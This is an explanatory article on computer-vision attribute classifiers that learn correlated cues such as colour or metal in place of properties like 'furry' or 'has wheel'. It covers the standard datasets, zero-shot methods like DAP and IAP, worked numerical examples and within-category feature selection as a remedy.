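# Attribute classifiers that learn correlated context instead of the named property

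## What is an attribute classifier, and when has it learned the wrong property?

An attribute classifier is a computer-vision model, trained on labelled photographs, that outputs a score for whether an image shows a nameable visual property, such as "furry", "metallic" or "has wheel". From 2009 on, several groups showed that such classifiers often detect something else that accompanied the property in the training photographs, such as a colour, a material or the kind of animal. For example, a "furry" classifier may respond to brown because most of the furry things in its training set were brown. It can then do well on brown dogs and bears but give a low score to a polar bear.

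### Attributes and what people wanted them for

*Visual Attributes* (Feris, Lampert and Parikh, 2017) defines attributes as mid-level semantic properties that categories share, where a category is the kind of object in the picture, such as a dog, a car or a species of bird. For example, a dog and a cat can both be "furry" (Maji, *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques*). Some attributes describe the whole object ("dark") and others describe a part of it ("has snout"). Because categories share attributes, a model that has learned fur from dogs and bears should recognize it on an animal that was not in its training pictures. Categories with pictures in the attribute classifiers' training data are called "seen", and all others are called "unseen".

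In 2009, most object recognition consisted of choosing a name from a fixed list. That year, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues proposed in *Describing Objects by their Attributes* "to shift the goal of recognition from naming to describing". A system that has only the names "horse" and "person" has no sensible output for a centaur. With attributes, it could at least report that an unfamiliar animal is "hairy and four-legged", or that a particular dog is spotty.

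Another reason to use attributes was a shortage of pictures. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, pointed out that the world contains tens of thousands of object categories but image collections exist for very few of them. Feris and colleagues give mushrooms as an example: ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, covers 30 kinds, while nature has more than ten thousand species. People can recognize an elephant without having seen a picture of one if they have read a description such as "large gray animals with long trunks".

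Attribute classifiers are also useful for search. A shopper may want to find shoes with pointed toes, and a police officer with only an eyewitness description may want to look through camera footage for a person who fits it.

### The standard pipeline

Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues, in *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, describe a procedure that nearly all the early work followed. Annotators label training images with the attributes they show, and a program converts each image into a long list of numbers. A learning algorithm then fits one classifier per attribute, independently of the others. Each classifier has to work on objects of any category.

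Farhadi and colleagues describe the middle step in full. They assume that someone has already drawn a box around the object, and inside it they measure colour, texture, edge orientation and "visual words", which are small patches described by the directions in which brightness changes. For colour, texture and visual words, the program matches each local measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of typical values (128, 256 and 1,000 of them respectively) and counts how often each value occurs. It sorts edge orientations into eight bins. It makes these histograms for the whole box and for each of six cells in a grid, since wheels, for example, tend to be near the bottom of an object. Together, the histograms form a list of 9,751 numbers per object.

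For the classifier, Chen and colleagues use logistic regression. Write $x_n$ for the list of numbers that describes image $n$ and $w$ for a list of weights of the same length. The score is the weighted sum $x_n^T w$, and training looks for the weights that make

$$\sum_n \log\left(1+\exp\left((1-2y_n)\,x_n^T w\right)\right)$$

as small as possible, where $y_n$ is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if it does not. When the attribute is present, a high score brings the image's term close to zero and a low score makes it large; when it is absent, the reverse holds. Every attribute has its own $w$ and its own sum. The "furry" classifier and the "dark" classifier therefore draw on the same colour, texture and shape numbers, and nothing in the training of one takes account of the other.

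### Three datasets

Farhadi and colleagues built the first of the datasets that recur in this literature. The larger part, aPascal, uses the roughly 12,000 objects in the training and validation images of PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard recognition benchmark with 20 categories of people, animals, vehicles and household things. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each object with 64 attributes. The other part, aYahoo, has the same kind of labels for images from Yahoo image search in twelve further categories. These categories resemble those in aPascal but combine attributes differently. They include wolf, which resembles dog, and centaur, which resembles person and horse, as well as carriage, jet ski and mug. Both parts have instance-level labels, which record what one particular image shows.

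Animals with Attributes (AwA) labels each kind of animal rather than each image. Its distribution page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal. The labels come from a table that cognitive scientists had drawn up years earlier for research on human reasoning, with 85 attribute values for each animal. Every zebra photograph therefore gets the same 85 values, whatever it shows. Maji mentions food habits among the attributes. A photograph of an animal that is not eating contains no direct evidence of its diet, so a classifier for such an attribute can only use things that correlate with diet. In 2017 ISTA released a replacement, AwA2, with 37,322 freely licensed images and the same animals and table.

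The third dataset, CUB, contains only birds. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes its 11,788 images of 200 species, with about 60 images for most species. Mechanical Turk workers answered 28 questions about each image, such as the colour of the belly or the shape of the beak, and their answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes. The labels are therefore instance-level, but Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels are more prone to annotation error and subjective judgement than species labels. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that it overlaps with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have already trained on some of the test images.

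### Scoring a classifier

Two measures come up often. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For average precision, all the images are ranked from highest to lowest score. At each image that truly has the attribute, precision is the share of images ranked there or higher that truly have it, and average precision is the mean of those shares.

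Farhadi and colleagues prefer AUC because it does not depend on how common the attribute is. Average precision does depend on this, because a random ranking scores close to the share of images that have the attribute. An average precision of 0.3 may therefore be excellent for a rare attribute and poor for a common one.

The choice of test images matters at least as much as the measure. Farhadi and colleagues distinguish "within category" tests, in which training and test objects come from the same categories, from "across category" tests, in which they come from different ones. Their classifiers reached an AUC of 0.834 on within category tests. However, a classifier that detects brown instead of fur can score as well as a real fur detector on such a test if fur and brown always occur together in the test animals. Across category tests measure cross-category generalization, which is correct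 detection of the attribute on categories absent from training.

### From attribute scores to unseen categories

Zero-shot recognition means recognizing a category from a list of its attributes, without any training image of it. The classic method, Direct Attribute Prediction or DAP, is due to Lampert and colleagues. One trains the attribute classifiers on seen categories and writes down, for each unseen category, which attributes it has. Adding a new category costs no more than writing that list, its "attribute signature" in the terms of *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014). For a new image $x$, DAP then picks the category whose list fits the classifiers' outputs best. In the notation of *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a benchmark comparison of such methods, the choice is

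$$f(x) = \underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}.$$

Here $a_m^c$ is the value of attribute $m$ for category $c$. The numerator is the probability the classifier assigns to that value given the image, and the denominator is how common the value is among the training categories. The division reduces the influence of very common values.

Suppose the two attributes are "furry" and "four-legged", and that 60% of the seen categories are furry and 80% are four-legged. The unseen categories are polar bear, hippopotamus and swan. Given a photograph of a polar bear, the "four-legged" classifier outputs a probability of 0.9. If the "furry" classifier detects fur, it might output 0.7, and the score for polar bear is then (0.7/0.6) × (0.9/0.8), or 1.31. If the "furry" classifier has learned "brown" instead, it might output only 0.2 because the bear's coat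 is white.

| Unseen category | Furry | Four-legged | DAP score if "furry" detects fur | DAP score if "furry" detects brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | yes | yes | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| Hippopotamus | no | yes | 0.84 | 2.25 |
| Swan | no | no | 0.38 | 1.00 |

One bad classifier is enough to move the bear from first place to last, behind the swan.

The product also treats the attributes as independent. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) calls this a significant limitation, since attributes are generally correlated. A classifier that has learned the wrong property makes the problem worse. If it has learned colour and the list also includes "brown", the animal's colour enters the product twice. Later methods are more accurate than DAP. In ISTA's results for AwA, on its recommended split into seen and unseen animals, DAP gets 44.1% of images right, averaged over categories,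 compared with 68.3% for the best method listed. DAP is still useful for studying attribute classifiers because its answer comes entirely from named scores, so one can trace a wrong category to the attribute that caused it.

### What counts as the fault

An attribute classifier has learned the wrong property when its score follows a correlated cue, which is an image property that tends to occur with the attribute in the training images but is not the attribute. The classifier fails on images where the cue and the attribute no longer occur together.

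A faulty "furry" classifier that relies on brownness would change its score if the colour changed and the fur stayed the same. While brown and furry still coincide, this doesn't reduce accuracy, and Farhadi and colleagues grant that the behaviour "is not necessarily undesirable". It becomes a problem when someone takes the prediction to mean that the object is furry. A classifier can also rely on the cue only partly, since its weights can mix fur texture and brownness in any proportion. Besides colour, the cue can be another attribute, as with the wheel classifier that learns "metallic", or the category as a whole, or a neighbouring object that falls inside the box.

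Random errors, such as those caused by a blurred photograph or a half-hidden animal, go in both directions, and more training images usually reduce them. A "furry" classifier that has learned to detect brown instead makes predictable errors, scoring white rabbits too low and brown leather bags too high. Another thousand photographs of brown bears would not correct these errors, because the bears are both brown and furry.

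A classifier meant to detect "furry" can learn "brown" instead, even if every "furry" label in its training set is correct. Labels are noisy, though. Farhadi and colleagues' labels agreed with those of Mechanical Turk workers 81.4% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 84.3% of the time. Class-level labels make it somewhat harder to separate labeling errors from learning the wrong property, because every photograph gets the attributes listed for its class, so a photograph of only an animal's head is still labeled for its tail.

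The hardest case to separate is an attribute that itself looks different on different objects. Chen and colleagues treat this as a problem in its own right and ask whether fluffiness on a dog looks the same as fluffiness on a towel. A classifier that has learned only canine fluffiness will miss the towel, so it fails a cross-category test just as a classifier that has learned "dog" does. One way to tell them apart is to show each a smooth, short-haired dog, which has the cue without the attribute. The classifier that learned "dog" will give it a high score, and the one that learned canine fluffiness should not. Visual resemblance can also mislead a classifier. Farhadi and colleagues report one that mistook a road bike's handlebar for a "horn". Handlebars and horns have similar shapes but do not appear together in the training pictures.

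### Why the word matters more than in naming objects

Context has long helped object recognizers, but Chen and colleagues argue that attributes are a different case. They describe a category as something like a bundle of co-occurring attributes, so learning the category properly involves learning which attributes go together. An attribute is one item in the bundle, and it is useful because it can appear without the others.

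People also act on an attribute's name. Chen and colleagues describe a shopper who asks for "pointy-toed" shoes and gets black ones, because the pointed shoes in the training set were mostly black. Someone who writes a description for zero-shot recognition likewise depends on the "furry" classifier detecting fur. So does anyone who reads or corrects the named scores in a concept bottleneck model, a later design that predicts the category from such scores.

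Reporting unusual features depends most of all on the classifier having learned the named property. Farhadi and colleagues wanted their system to point out a bird whose tail is not visible, or an aeroplane without its wing. Such a report is informative only when an object departs from what is normal for its category, and the usual correlations fail in those images. If the "tail" classifier responds to birds in general, it will give that bird a high score, and the system will not report the missing tail.

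## Why do labelled images fail to single out the named property?

A "tail" classifier can end up responding to birds in general because nothing in its training labels rules that out. Each label records only whether an image has the attribute, not which aspect of the image the label refers to. A photograph of a bird with a tail also shows feathers, and often a branch or some sky.

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, illustrate the difficulty by showing five photographs and asking which attribute the first three have and the last two lack. The intended answer is "furry", but "brown", "has ears" and "land-dwelling" fit equally well, as do combinations such as "brown and land-dwelling". A learning algorithm works with lists of numbers, so it can also learn properties that have no name.

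More photographs help only if they rule out other properties that fit the existing labels. A white rabbit labelled "yes" would rule out "brown" but not "has ears" or "land-dwelling". An elephant labelled "no" would rule out both of those, since it has ears and lives on land but isn't furry.

### Many sets of weights fit the same labels

A classifier's weights $w$ define a direction, and images further along it score higher. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that standard training can tie an attribute to any direction that happens to separate the positive training images from the negative ones.

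Suppose a linear classifier for "furry" receives two numbers per image, brownness and fur texture, each between −1 and 1. Every training image is either brown and furry, at (1, 1), or neither, at (−1, −1). These score $w_1 + w_2$ and $-(w_1 + w_2)$, so any weights with a positive sum separate them perfectly. The weights (0, 1) give a fur detector and (1, 0) a brown detector. The weights (2, −1) also work, even though more fur lowers the score. With those weights, a white rabbit at (−1, 1) scores −3 and a brown leather bag at (1, −1) scores 3.

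Something other than the labels has to determine which pair of weights the classifier learns. The usual training procedure, which Jayaraman and colleagues use as their baseline, adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the penalty gives brownness and fur equal weights. If the program instead recorded brownness on a scale from −3 to 3, the images would lie at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the same penalty would give brownness three times the weight of fur. The result would then depend on a choice of units that has nothing to do with the meaning of "furry".

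Real descriptions are much longer, which makes the problem worse. Farhadi and colleagues used 9,751 numbers per object and 5,000 training images, so there are at least 4,751 independent directions $v$ for which $x_n^T v = 0$ on every training image. Adding any of them to $w$ leaves the training scores unchanged but can change the scores of new images. The penalty on squared weights sets the components of $w$ along these directions to zero, which is a sensible convention, but the labels provide no evidence for it.

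### Why marking the place does not settle it

In object recognition, an annotator can reduce the ambiguity by outlining the object, since each pixel then belongs to only one object of interest, as Jayaraman and colleagues note. But attributes can share pixels. The same pixels can show that a wooden bowl is brown, round and shiny, and an outline of the furry part of a brown bear is also an outline of the brown part. For some attributes, such as Jayaraman and colleagues' example of "pointiness", it is unclear what the annotator should outline.

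Most early datasets marked objects with boxes rather than outlines, and boxes include background. A ball that touches all four sides of its box fills only 79% of it. A box around a horse contains the grass between its legs and perhaps a rider. A program that counts the colours and textures in that box puts the grass in the same histograms as the horse, so a "four-legged" classifier can give weight to grass.

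### Few combinations appear in training

A vocabulary of $k$ yes-or-no attributes allows $2^k$ combinations. The aPascal dataset has 64 attributes, which allow about 18 billion billion combinations, but only roughly 12,000 objects. Even 14 attributes would allow more combinations than there are objects. Most of these combinations never occur in nature (no animal has both flippers and hooves), and Jayaraman and colleagues claim only that training may show a fraction of the plausible ones.

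Training images don't need to cover every combination of attributes to separate "furry" from "brown", as long as they include furry things that aren't brown and brown things that aren't furry. But 64 attributes form 2,016 pairs, each of which needs such examples, and a mixture of several cues can substitute for an attribute even when no single cue does. The usual combinations are also most likely to stop holding in new categories.

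### A worked example

Suppose the training set does contain exceptions. It has 100 images, and every label is correct and describes the particular image.

| | Brown | Not brown |
|---|---|---|
| Furry | 45 | 5 |
| Not furry | 5 | 45 |

Suppose also that the program reads colour perfectly but reads texture correctly only 85% of the time, whatever the colour. This is plausible because fur is harder to measure than colour in a small or blurred photograph.

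A classifier that calls everything brown "furry" gets 90 of the 100 images right, and one that relies on texture alone gets 85 right. A good learning algorithm would combine the two readings, using their likelihood ratios to decide how much each one counts. Brown occurs in 45 of the 50 furry images and in 5 of the 50 others, so a brown reading multiplies the odds of "furry" by 9. A furry texture reading multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

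The best rule for combining the colour and texture readings gives the same yes-or-no answer as colour alone on every image, and texture only makes that answer more or less confident. When the two readings agree, the answer is the same either way. When they disagree, colour is the stronger evidence. Among the images that are brown but have a smooth texture reading, an average of 6.75 are furry animals whose texture the program misread (15% of 45), and 4.25 are brown things that really are smooth (85% of 5). "Furry" is therefore the better guess, with a probability of 61%. By symmetry, "not furry" is the better guess for an image that isn't brown but has a furry texture reading.

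On new categories, fur and colour may be unrelated, with 25 images in each cell of the table.

| Rule | Correct on the training mix | Correct on new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 50% |
| Texture only | 85% | 85% |
| Best combination for the training mix | 90% | 50% |

The combined rule retains some of the texture information. If it outputs a score rather than a yes or no, its AUC (the chance that a furry image outscores one that isn't furry) is 0.68 on the new categories, compared with 0.96 on the training mix. A rule using texture alone would have had an AUC of 0.85 on both.

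A training set ten times as large would have the same proportions and therefore the same likelihood ratios, so the best rule would not change. It would change if the program read texture correctly more than 90% of the time, because texture would then outweigh colour and the combined rule would follow texture in both settings. This threshold rises as the exceptions become rarer: with 49, 1, 1 and 49 images in the four cells, the program would have to read texture correctly more than 98% of the time.

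Labels can fail to single out "furry" in two ways. If the training images contain no exceptions, the labels fit "brown" and "furry" equally well. If they contain a few, the labels favour "furry" as the definition, but a classifier with imperfect measurements still makes fewer training errors by relying on brown. Training rewards accuracy on images like the training ones, and relying on colour achieves that.

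### When the label belongs to the category

In the example, every image had its own label. Animals with Attributes (AwA) has labels only for whole classes, so the 4,250 entries in its table are used in place of about 2.6 million labels on individual images.

Class-level labels turn an attribute into a list of categories. If "furry" is true of bear, dog, cat and rabbit and false of the other animals, then a classifier that recognizes each training animal and looks up its entry reproduces every training label without measuring fur. Its attribute accuracy is at least as high as its accuracy at naming animals, because many naming mistakes leave the attribute label correct, as when a cow mistaken for a horse still gets "has hooves".

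A classifier that identifies the animal and looks up its attributes can even score higher than a flawless detector of the attribute. Suppose the tail is outside the frame in a fifth of the photographs of animals with tails, but these photographs are still labelled "tail". A perfect tail detector would disagree with the label on all of them, while the lookup would agree. Training counts the detector's correct answers as errors, so it pushes the weights towards features that identify the animal.

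Two attributes can also have identical lists. Consider a training set with only four animals:

| Animal | Has hooves | Grazes |
|---|---|---|
| Horse (seen) | yes | yes |
| Cow (seen) | yes | yes |
| Lion (seen) | no | no |
| Seal (seen) | no | no |
| Pig (unseen) | yes | no |
| Kangaroo (unseen) | no | yes |

The "hooves" and "grazes" classifiers train on the same images with the same labels. The penalty on squared weights gives the training problem only one solution, so both classifiers learn identical weights. They therefore give the same answer for a pig, and that answer is wrong for one of the two attributes. More photographs of horses, cows, lions and seals would not help, because each would carry the same label for both attributes. Separating the attributes requires either a new category that has one but not the other, or labels for individual images, which might mark a horse standing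 in long grass as "grazes" but not as "has visible hooves".

In AwA, 40 of the 50 animals are seen, which makes identical lists less likely than with four. But the training set provides only 40 examples for identifying an attribute, however many photographs it contains. If a cue has a 90% chance of agreeing with the attribute on each animal, and the animals are independent of one another, the chance that it agrees on all 40 is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. Among a thousand such cues, around 15 would match the attribute on every seen animal. Related animals share many properties, so the true number is probably higher.

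The same problem arises with weighted sums of attributes. For the 40 seen animals, AwA's attribute table has 40 rows, so at most 40 of its 85 columns are linearly independent. At least 45 attributes are therefore exact weighted sums of the others on those animals, but the same weights need not hold for the ten unseen ones. *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) gives a related warning that using such a table to choose which attributes to keep can overfit and favour the seen categories, because the table has only one row per category.

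### Inferring attributes from categories alone

Besides Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP), Lampert and colleagues proposed Indirect Attribute Prediction (IAP), which makes the lookup explicit. It trains a classifier that distinguishes only the seen categories and computes every attribute from its output:

$$p(a_m \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a_m \mid y_k)\, p(y_k \mid x).$$

Here $p(y_k \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows seen category $k$, and $p(a_m \mid y_k)$ is 1 if the table gives that category the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The score for an attribute is the total probability of the seen categories that have it, and no step in the calculation detects the attribute itself. For instance, a photograph of a Persian cat, an unseen category, might get 0.6 for Siamese cat, 0.25 for rabbit, 0.1 for wolf and 0.05 for dolphin. Its "furry" score is then 0.95 and its "lives in water"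 score is 0.05.

If direct classifiers detect the named properties, they should beat this method on unseen animals. Gan, Yang and Gong (2016), in *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, ran both methods as baselines for their own, which tries to make image features look alike across categories. They gave both the same input, 4,096 numbers per image from a deep network. They trained on 40 animals and tested on the ten unseen ones in AwA, and trained on 150 species and tested on 50 in the bird dataset CUB. The AUC figures are averages over all attributes, multiplied by 100.

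| Method | Attribute AUC, AwA | Attribute AUC, CUB | Zero-shot accuracy, AwA | Zero-shot accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAP | 79.2 | 74.9 | 49.4% | 34.9% |
| DAP | 78.9 | 72.1 | 58.9% | 39.8% |

The method that uses only the seen categories detects attributes as well as the direct classifiers on AwA and better than them on CUB. Resemblance to known animals is enough to reach an average AUC of 79 on unseen animals, so that score is not evidence that classifiers detect the properties they are named after.

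These figures don't prove that the direct classifiers also work by resemblance. Two methods can reach the same average while succeeding on different attributes. The zero-shot columns show that the outputs do differ, since DAP is 9.5 percentage points better on AwA at naming the unseen animal from its attribute scores. One likely reason is that IAP computes all 85 scores from the same 40 probabilities. If it mistakes the Persian cat for a Siamese, all 85 scores shift towards the Siamese's attributes. DAP's 85 classifiers can make separate mistakes, some of which cancel out.

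The near-tie between IAP and DAP predates deep features. Gan and colleagues quote AUCs of 74.0 for IAP and 72.8 for DAP from the original publications, which came out before these features existed. Deep features might still help explain the tie in later results. Gan and colleagues note that the features come from training on object recognition, so they may already sort images by category before any attribute classifier is applied.

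The choice of test animals is a more serious limitation. AwA's standard split has ten fixed unseen animals, and a classifier can score well by relying on resemblance when each has a close relative among the seen ones. Rossi (2024) tested whether zero-shot scores depend systematically on which categories are seen and unseen. Whatever the size of that effect, a 0.3-point gap on a single split isn't enough to rank two methods.

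Gan and colleagues' results fit the idea that resemblance between animals explains some attributes better than others. Their method improved greatly on DAP for "muscle" and "domestic", which animals of very different appearance share. It hardly helped with "swim", which they attribute to the swimming animals looking alike. A classifier that detects "looks like a whale or a seal" would already do well on "swim", even for unseen animals, leaving little room for improvement. Resemblance to any one seen animal is a poor guide to whether an animal is domestic.

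### Attributes that no photograph shows

Besides food habits, AwA's invisible attributes include "smelly", "nocturnal", "timid" and "hibernate". The table records how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal, so the entry for skunk under "smelly" reflects the animal's reputation. A classifier for such an attribute can learn only from correlated cues.

Descriptions for zero-shot recognition mix visible and invisible attributes. The lecture slides *learning using attributes* give the example of the aye-aye, a lemur that is nocturnal, lives in trees and has large eyes and long middle fingers. A photograph can show the eyes and fingers, but a classifier for "nocturnal" would have to rely on something that nocturnal animals tend to share, such as large eyes.

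A classifier that learns correlated context instead of the named property could still score well on unseen animals. Suppose the only plankton eater among them is a whale. A whale in the sea looks very different from a pig or a leopard, so a classifier that detects whales, or just open water, could rank the images for "eats plankton" almost perfectly without any evidence of what the animals eat.

A classifier can also score well on one attribute by luck, even with thousands of test images. A class-level label is the same for all images of an animal, so a test on ten unseen animals has closer to ten data points. If five of the ten have the attribute and the classifier ranks whole animals at random, keeping each animal's images together, the AUC varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 19 points and reaches 70 or more about one time in six. Real rankings mix images of different animals,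 so the true uncertainty is smaller, but still large for any single attribute.

The standard pipeline will train a classifier even for a word with no visual content. Gan and colleagues' averages for AwA cover all 85 attributes, so "smelly" counts towards them as much as "furry" does. The "furry" classifier does not necessarily work the same way as the "smelly" one, because fur is visible and a classifier can learn from it directly.

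### What image-by-image labels add

Even for visible attributes, AwA can't show whether a classifier detects the attribute or recognises the category and looks the attribute up. Its test labels are class-level, like its training labels, so they also favour the lookup. Telling the two apart requires images that contradict what is normal for their category, and finding those images takes instance-level labels.

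Jayaraman and colleagues built such a test for CUB and for 25 of the aPascal/aYahoo attributes. They averaged the labels of each seen category's images and applied a threshold to get the category's typical value for each attribute. Then, for each attribute, they kept only the images that violate the typical value, such as an albino elephant for "grey" or a cat with hidden ears for "ear". They call this set "hard-seen". A classifier that recognized every category perfectly and looked up the typical value would get every image in the set wrong. No such set exists for AwA, because no image's labels can differ from its category's.

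Labelling the attributes of each object individually is expensive. *COCO Attributes*, a project to label objects in everyday photographs, estimated that labelling 180,000 objects with 200 attributes would cost $60,480, with seven cents going to the worker and 1.4 cents to Amazon for each task of 50 images. Labelling only the 10% of objects most likely to have each attribute would cut the cost to $6,048. But if likelihood is estimated from an object's category, this would miss exceptions such as white rabbits and albino elephants. Even when researchers have instance-level labels, they don't always keep them. Some working on concept bottleneck models have replaced the ones in CUB with a majority vote for each species.

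## Does selecting features within one category at a time help?

Labels on individual images make it possible to compare objects of the same category that have the attribute with those that lack it. Farhadi and colleagues used this comparison in the first remedy, which they proposed in the same 2009 paper that described the problem.

Farhadi and colleagues' main example is a "wheel" classifier trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains. Metal surrounds every wheel in these images, so a classifier that detects metal can do about as well as one that detects wheels, and it will keep doing well on new photographs of cars. They expect it to "fail miserably" on a wooden carriage, which has wheels but little metal around them. They attribute the failure to differences between the correlations in the training and test data. They think this problem will always come up, because any dataset is small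 compared with the complexity of the world.

They chose aYahoo's categories to produce such differences. A correlation coefficient is 1 when two attributes are always present or absent together and 0 when they are unrelated. In aPascal, "wheel" and "metallic" have a correlation of 0.71. In aYahoo, which includes wooden carriages as well as metal mugs and buildings, it is only 0.17.

### Comparing cars with cars

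Farhadi and colleagues point out that choosing features (the numbers that describe an image) by how well they predict on held-out images does not help here, though it is a common way to make a classifier generalize better. The held-out images show the same categories as the training images, so a feature that records metal still predicts wheels and is selected.

Their method selects features inside each category:

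1. For one category, such as cars, fit a classifier that separates the examples with wheels from those without, with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. Repeat this for buses, trains and the other categories.
2. Collect every feature that received a non-zero weight in at least one category.
3. Train a single "wheel" classifier on the images of all categories, using only the collected features.

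The classifier in step 1 is a logistic regression that minimizes the same training error as the standard pipeline, summed over one category's images only, but with a different penalty, $\lambda \sum_d |w_d|$. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $d$ runs over the 9,751 features. This L1 penalty pulls a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is, so a feature gets a non-zero weight only if it reduces the training error fast enough to outweigh $\lambda$. A penalty on squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so weights become small but rarely reach zero.

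"Cars without wheels" are less strange than they sound. The part labels record what is visible, so a car gets "no wheel" if tall grass or another car hides its wheels. Such a car is still metallic. Suppose a training set has 100 cars and 100 cats, and each image has one feature that measures metal and one that measures round shapes. The average readings are:

| Images | Metal | Round shapes |
|---|---|---|
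| 60 cars with visible wheels | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 40 cars without visible wheels | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 cats | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Before any feature has a weight, the classifier predicts the average label $\bar{y}$ for every image. As feature $d$ gains weight, the training error initially falls at the rate $\left|\sum_n (y_n - \bar{y})\,x_{nd}\right|$. Over all 200 images, this rate is 21 for metal and 15.6 for round shapes, so metal looks like the better wheel feature. Over the cars alone, it is 7.2 for round shapes and exactly 0 for metal, because metal has the same average in cars with and without visible wheels. With $\lambda = 5$, selecting features using only the cars keeps round shapes and leaves out metal.

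The cats don't affect feature selection because there are no cats with wheels to compare with cats without them. They return as negative examples in the final step, but by then the metal feature is no longer available. Aashish Sheshadri's 2012 slides, adapted from Hoiem's slides on the work of Farhadi and colleagues, give the final classifier as a linear support vector machine (SVM), which, like logistic regression, scores an image by a weighted sum.

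Selection determines which features the final classifier can use, but not the weights it gives them. The final classifier is still trained on all categories together, where wheels and metal remain correlated. If selection within any one category picks a metal feature, the final classifier can give it a large weight. Combining features from many categories makes this more likely. If each of 20 categories had an independent 5% chance of selecting a given irrelevant feature, the chance that at least one would select it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

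Comparing cars only with other cars can also introduce new correlated cues. Cars with hidden wheels may differ from cars with visible wheels in viewpoint or in what stands in front of them, so a feature that responds to side views of vehicles could be selected as a wheel feature. That feature at least wouldn't depend on metal, and it might carry over to a carriage photographed from the side.

### Correlation between predictions as a test

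Farhadi and colleagues trained "wheel" and "metallic" classifiers on aPascal, where the two attributes have a correlation of 0.71, and tested them on aYahoo, where the correlation is 0.17. If both classifiers detected the properties they are named after, their predictions on aYahoo would have a correlation close to 0.17. With all the features, the correlation was 0.56, so the classifiers had carried over part of the correlation in the training set. Selecting features reduced the correlation between predictions to 0.28, which removed nearly three quarters of the excess over the true value.

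As an idealized case, suppose the "metallic" classifier is perfect and the "wheel" score is a weighted sum of true wheel presence and true metal, both scaled to the same spread. On aYahoo, metal would need about half the weight of wheels to produce a correlation of 0.56, and about an eighth to produce 0.28. Under these assumptions, the selected-feature classifier still relies on metal, though much less than before.

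Errors in the real classifiers can distort the test in both directions. Random errors lower the correlation between two sets of predictions. A useless "wheel" classifier that gave random scores, for example, would have zero correlation with "metallic". A fall from 0.56 to 0.28 could therefore partly reflect a less accurate classifier, and the remaining 0.28 could understate the reliance on metal. But the "metallic" classifier may itself use wheels, which would raise the correlation even if the "wheel" classifier were sound.

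Wheel and metal are also an illustrative pair. For attributes more generally, Farhadi and colleagues plot a histogram of the differences between predicted and true correlations on aYahoo. They conclude that training on all features carries over correlations specific to the training set and that feature selection reduces them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

Although selecting features lowered the correlation, it did not improve detection accuracy over using all features on aPascal test images, which show the same 20 categories as the training images. Farhadi and colleagues expected no gain because the correlations are the same in training and testing.

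They then ran two tests on categories absent from training. In the first, they trained on all but one of the aPascal categories and tested on the one left out. "Engine", "snout" and "furry" carried over well, but "taillight", "cloth" and "rein" did not, and selection improved these considerably. In the second test, they trained on aPascal and tested on aYahoo. "Wing", "door", "headlight" and "taillight" carried over poorly, and selection improved them, while attributes that already carried over well scored about the same with or without it.

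One would expect this pattern if selection removes misleading cues. An attribute classifier that already works on new categories has few such cues to remove, while one that fails on them is more likely to depend on a cue that changed between the two datasets. However, Farhadi and colleagues present these results as curves over attributes and do not give an average gain, so the pattern is clearer than its size.

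Selection also did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar categories. Sheshadri's slides on the work of Farhadi and colleagues list average AUC by type of attribute for classifiers trained on aPascal:

| Type of attribute | Tested on aPascal | Tested on aYahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 0.794 | 0.726 |
| Materials | 0.739 | 0.645 |
| Shape | 0.739 | 0.677 |

These aPascal figures are below the 0.834 in the original paper, so the two calculations must differ, perhaps in which attributes they include. The drop from one dataset to the other is more informative than the levels. Materials lose about 39% of their margin over chance (0.5), compared with 23% for parts and 26% for shape. One possible reason is that materials depend heavily on colour and texture, which objects of one kind often share. In the slides, the five worst attributes on aYahoo are "leather", "clear", "cloth" and two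 parts, "wing" and "handlebars". The five best are all parts, including "eye", "head" and "side mirror".

The ranking also depends on the test categories. "Clear" (transparent) ranks at the top when Farhadi and colleagues leave out one aPascal category at a time, but near the bottom on aYahoo. An attribute's score on a dozen new categories is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on others.

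### Three tasks that depend on the attribute's name

Farhadi and colleagues also tested tasks in which a classifier that detects the wrong property gives wrong answers even if it separates its training images well.

| Task | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a new category from a written description | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Reporting that a typical attribute is absent | 54.8% | 68.2% |
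| Reporting that an unexpected attribute is present | 24.5% | 47.3% |

For the first task, they wrote a list of attributes for each of the twelve aYahoo categories. A goat, for example, has legs, horns, a head, a torso and feet, and is furry. The system assigned each image to the category whose list was nearest to its predicted attributes. Its accuracy of 32.5% is well above the 8% or so expected from guessing among twelve equally common categories, but it was wrong for about two images in three.

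For comparison, Farhadi and colleagues used a rule that gives an image the category of the most similar example photograph. This rule needed about eight photographs per category to match the written descriptions when it used the original 9,751 features, and almost 100 when it used only the scores for named attributes.

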